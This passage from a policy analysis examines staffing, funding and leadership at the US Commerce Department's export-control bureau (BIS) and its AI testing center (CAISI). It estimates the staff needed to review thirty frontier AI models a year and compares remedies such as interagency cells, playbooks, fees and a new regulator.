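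BIS had also removed license conditions without consulting the departments that wanted them. The Defense Department identified seven such cases, all after the Operating Committee had agreed to the conditions. BIS acknowledged five and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant to the sale. It relied on a 2014 memorandum that Defense officials considered outdated and confusing. BIS may well be right about those five licenses, but a license for model weights would consist mostly of conditions on security, staff and copying. If BIS could remove a condition without consulting the other departments, they would have less reason to agree to a license.

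GAO recommended that Commerce give reviewers access to all relevant information, consult them before changing conditions, agree with them on new written guidance, and draw up a long-term workforce plan. Commerce accepted all four recommendations.

### BIS's staff

BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, 182 more than in 2013. The supply-chain office received 104 of the new positions and Export Enforcement 76. Export Administration gained one, from 217 to 218, although the license applications it processed rose 53% between 2013 and 2023, to 37,943. Applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174. Its total workload grew less than applications did, because requests to classify items fell by a third.

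Nobody can say whether 218 is the right number. BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, to guide its budgets through 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS couldn't explain what had happened to the plan, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

By April 2026, BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a drop of 19%, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted in Transport Topics, *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That percentage is consistent with GAO's count of 533 filled positions (585 positions minus 52 vacancies). BIS would then have had about 432 employees left.

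Some of the departures were from the supply-chain office, which had lost about half of its roughly 85 people, and do not affect export controls. But nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of the unit's twelve most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and the office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

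BIS aimed to hire 100 people by July, which would have restored its headcount but not the lost experience. Bloomberg reported that BIS's budget rose 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement positions from 299 to 669 for fiscal 2027. Export Administration would get $11.7 million and 38 positions for engineers and other technical experts, mainly to support enforcement cases. Another $20 million would pay for tariff investigations. The total request is $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

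Kessler said his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as reported in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is possible but hard to predict, because $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties BIS imposed in 2025 came from one company, Cadence Design Systems. More agents would help against chip smuggling, but they would do little for AI models until BIS has rules on models to enforce.

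### Slower licenses and a silent blacklist

In July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick and Kessler that BIS's work appeared to have "ground to a halt". Her letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) says that the average license took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and that Commerce had lost about 20% of its staff. That staffing figure covers the whole department and is separate from Bloomberg's 19% for BIS.

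The average had already reached 60 days in 2024, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, so most of the increase since 2023 came under the previous administration, before the staff departures of 2025. Those departures therefore cannot be its main cause.

The average may also leave out the worst delays, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. Some companies in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) had applications pending for one to two years. Only 30% of the companies surveyed thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for other export control agencies. The companies want licenses, so they are not neutral, but that applies equally to both figures.

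BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, roughly a fifth fewer than in 2023. Bloomberg's sources put the fall from 2024 at about 25%. A person familiar with the bureau blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications. If BIS processed nothing during the shutdown, the two causes together would account for a 25% fall. This is a better defense than Warren allows for in her letter, but it doesn't explain why BIS suspended licensing for months in early 2025.

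The gap in Entity List additions is harder to blame on the shutdown or a lack of applications. BIS added 465 parties in 2023 and 142 in 2025. Warren wrote that it had added none since October 9, 2025, more than nine months before her letter. She mentions "four additions" in 2026 in one question, but this seems to be a slip, since she writes elsewhere in the letter that BIS had published four regulatory notices that year. She also cited a Reuters report that officials had held off listing more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, that the government had flagged as security risks. If the report is right, staff had already done much of the work and a senior official had decided not to use it.

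Warren asked how many people had left BIS, whether staffing explained the delays, and whether the interagency committees still met regularly. She wanted answers by August 12. There is no known public reply.

### CAISI's money and leadership

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In a letter supporting more money for NIST, members of the U.S. House (2026) wrote that Congress had given the institute $1.85 billion, including $10 million for CAISI. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its fiscal 2026 funding to about $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. Before Mythos Preview appeared,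 the administration requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027.

There is no reliable public count of CAISI's staff, but its budget sets a rough limit on its size. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year and adds about 30% for overhead, contracts and computing. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million budget pays for about 33 people. Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

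CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October the administration had renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the unit's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the office as "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

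Moving officials closer to the White House could give them badly needed influence over decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order and that its director was briefed, but that the results had little effect on what happened. But testers who work for the decision-makers may find it harder to report that a model is safer, or more dangerous, than those decision-makers would like.

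Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

### The skills the work needs

Five kinds of specialists would have to work together on a controlled model, and few people have more than one of these skills.

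| Expertise | Main tasks | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Building tests and finding the best a model can do | Pay |
| Security | Inspecting how developers protect weights and watch accounts | Pay and clearances |
| Intelligence | Tracing front companies and judging foreign models | Clearances |
| Regulatory drafting | Turning a test result into a rule or an order | Turnover |
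| Licensing | Classifying models and deciding applications | Turnover |

IFP's cost estimate assumes a salary of about $195,000, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. An experienced researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times as much. The government can still attract some very good people, such as Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. But it can't count on finding dozens of specialists who will accept such a large pay cut.

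Hiring is also slow. A federal agency typically takes about 100 days to fill a job, and a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. If the two steps happen in sequence, a tester hired after a worrying model launch may not see the classified benchmark until developers have replaced that model. Agencies therefore have to start clearing likely recruits before they need them.

Many of the people who know the most about frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and may still own shares. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Selling the shares solves that problem, but for a year new officials normally also avoid cases involving a former employer. If three companies account for most reviews, a tester who must avoid one of them misses about a third of the work. A small team therefore has to recruit from several companies,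 or it may have nobody free to test a particular company's model.

### How many people thirty reviews a year would take

Suppose the government reviews 30 models a year and each review takes six people four weeks. The reviews would then take 720 person-weeks a year. If each employee works 45 weeks a year, after holidays, training and illness, the reviews would need 16 full-time staff. All of these inputs are assumptions. If each review took six weeks instead, they would need 24 staff.

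Sixteen is enough only if developers space out their launches. If thirty models a year each take four weeks to review, an average of 2.3 reviews are under way at any time, but the number varies. The table assumes that reviews begin at random times and that none waits for another to finish.

| Reviews the team can run at once | People at work | Staff needed to allow for absences | Share of the year when more reviews are under way |
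|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 41% |
| 3 | 18 | 21 | 20% |
| 4 | 24 | 28 | 8% |
| 5 | 30 | 35 | 3% |

A team of 16 could therefore handle two reviews comfortably but would be short of people about two-fifths of the time. A team of 28 would rarely fall behind. Launches probably cluster more than the table assumes, since companies hurry to answer a competitor's new model. When the team is too small, officials have to delay a launch or test less carefully, which would treat a company worse just because it launched in a busy month.

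Besides running reviews, staff will have to build and update tests. IFP expects that a test can last for years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic for cyber tests, which will have to get harder as models improve. A plausible team might have 28 people running reviews, 12 building tests, six each for security and licensing, four each for intelligence and drafting, and eight support staff, for a total of 68. At IFP's rates, this team would cost about $31 million a year, roughly a sixth of the increase that BIS wants for enforcement.

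These numbers are guesses, except for the 28, which follows from the assumptions above. Still, they suggest the right scale. CAISI could afford about 33 people by the earlier estimate, so 28 reviewers would leave about five people for its research, standards work and tests of Chinese models.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main benefit | Earliest effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
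| Special hiring authority | Better pay for scarce specialists | Months | Still pays less than AI companies |
| Standing interagency cell | The same people handle every urgent case | Weeks | Members may lack power to decide |
| Written playbooks | The same steps for every company | Weeks | Out of date without regular revision |
| Rehearsals | Gaps appear before an emergency | Weeks | Time taken from urgent work |
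| Outside evaluators | Extra testers in busy months | Months | Ties to developers |
| Fees | Money grows with the workload | After a new law | Dependence on the companies that pay |
| New regulator | One body is responsible | Years | Disruption during the move |

NIST can already pay some senior scientists more than the normal federal maximum. It can also borrow researchers from universities and staff from other agencies, though IFP considers such loans too piecemeal even for a minimal CAISI. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation to raise private money for fellowships and other projects. Congress should be careful about who contributes, because a tester whose fellowship depends on an AI company's money has a conflict of interest.

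A standing cell would keep named officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy, the NSA and CAISI on call, with clearances and shared files ready. This would directly address GAO's complaint about scattered information. The government tends to create temporary groups instead. According to IFP, the White House quickly set up an interagency task force after Mythos Preview appeared, but the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. In October 2026 the administration formed another temporary group, under the director of national intelligence, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A group that disbands after reporting can give good advice, but it can't respond when someone finds a jailbreak a year later.

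A playbook for the cell might fill ten pages and set out which test to run first, whom to call at each company, who must agree to an order, and what reasons the order must include. BIS's 2014 memorandum was in force for years while the departments disagreed about what it meant and whether they had ever accepted it. To avoid this, each department should sign the playbook, which should also include a date for revision.

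Rehearsals take little staff time. A two-day exercise for twelve people, held twice a year, adds up to about ten person-weeks. The participants could replay June 12, starting with a company's report of a jailbreak, and ask the developer's staff to take part. During the exercise, somebody would probably ask how Anthropic could tell foreigners from Americans before any order went out.

Outside evaluators are the best way to handle busy months, since the government would not have to employ extra testers all year. British testers already share research and model testing with CAISI under an agreement. The draft Great American AI Act would go further and have the government license independent organizations to audit frontier developers. The government should choose the evaluator for each review, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Only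 cleared testers could use the classified benchmark, so some work would have to stay inside the government.

Fees could pay for all this. The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviews since the 1990s. If fees from thirty reviews a year had to cover the $31 million team, each fee would be about $1 million. That is trivial for a company with billions in monthly revenue but not for a university or a startup, so small developers would need an exemption. ECRA forbids BIS to charge for license applications, so Congress would have to change the law or attach the fee to testing instead.

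The most ambitious remedy is a new regulator, which several pending bills propose. It would give companies a single point of contact and make clear who is responsible for mistakes. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense department, because Commerce's mission of promoting business can conflict with safety. But a move would not create new experts, and the first year or two would go to setting up offices and systems and writing job descriptions. The cell, the playbook and the rehearsals could start while Congress decides, and a new regulator could take them over.

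Another, narrower proposal would reform licensing itself. The bipartisan Senate bill described in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) includes technical advisory committees, which could help BIS with unfamiliar technology.

### Whether direction matters more than headcount

Many complaints about BIS concern the people in charge. Bloomberg's sources said Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, which his predecessors rarely did, and that Lutnick often demanded the final word. When companies complained about delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him. Former officials quoted in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) described "chaos" and "micromanaging". *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz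 and Larson, 2026) reported that Commerce had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite warnings from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

If the account of Kessler's role is accurate, hiring more licensing officers would not help much. BIS processed about 122 applications per working day in 2025. An under secretary who spent three minutes on each would need about six hours a day, and additional staff would only increase the number of applications waiting for him.

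The administration rejects this account. The person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. A White House spokesman called the administration's approach "nimble and hands-on" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over. BIS's annual report offers some evidence that the change was deliberate. BIS granted only 16 new licenses to companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, after more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. Supporters can reasonably call that careful review, even if it takes longer.

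The evidence that direction is the main constraint is strong for the blacklist, where officials reportedly had the names and chose not to act. It is fairly strong for the June order, since CAISI had tested the model and decision-makers seem to have made little use of the results. It is weaker for licensing, because Bloomberg's sources also cited staff losses and the shutdown, and the largest increase in the average came in 2024.

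Headcount would matter much more under a permanent system with thirty reviews a year. An agency with enough staff for two reviews cannot run four at once, however clear the policy is. But Congress should not expect new testers to make decisions more consistent if senior officials remain free to ignore them. One inexpensive safeguard would be to give political appointees five days to overrule a staff recommendation on a model. They would have to explain their reasons in writing and send a copy to the departments that took part in the review. If they did not overrule the recommendation within five days, it would take effect.
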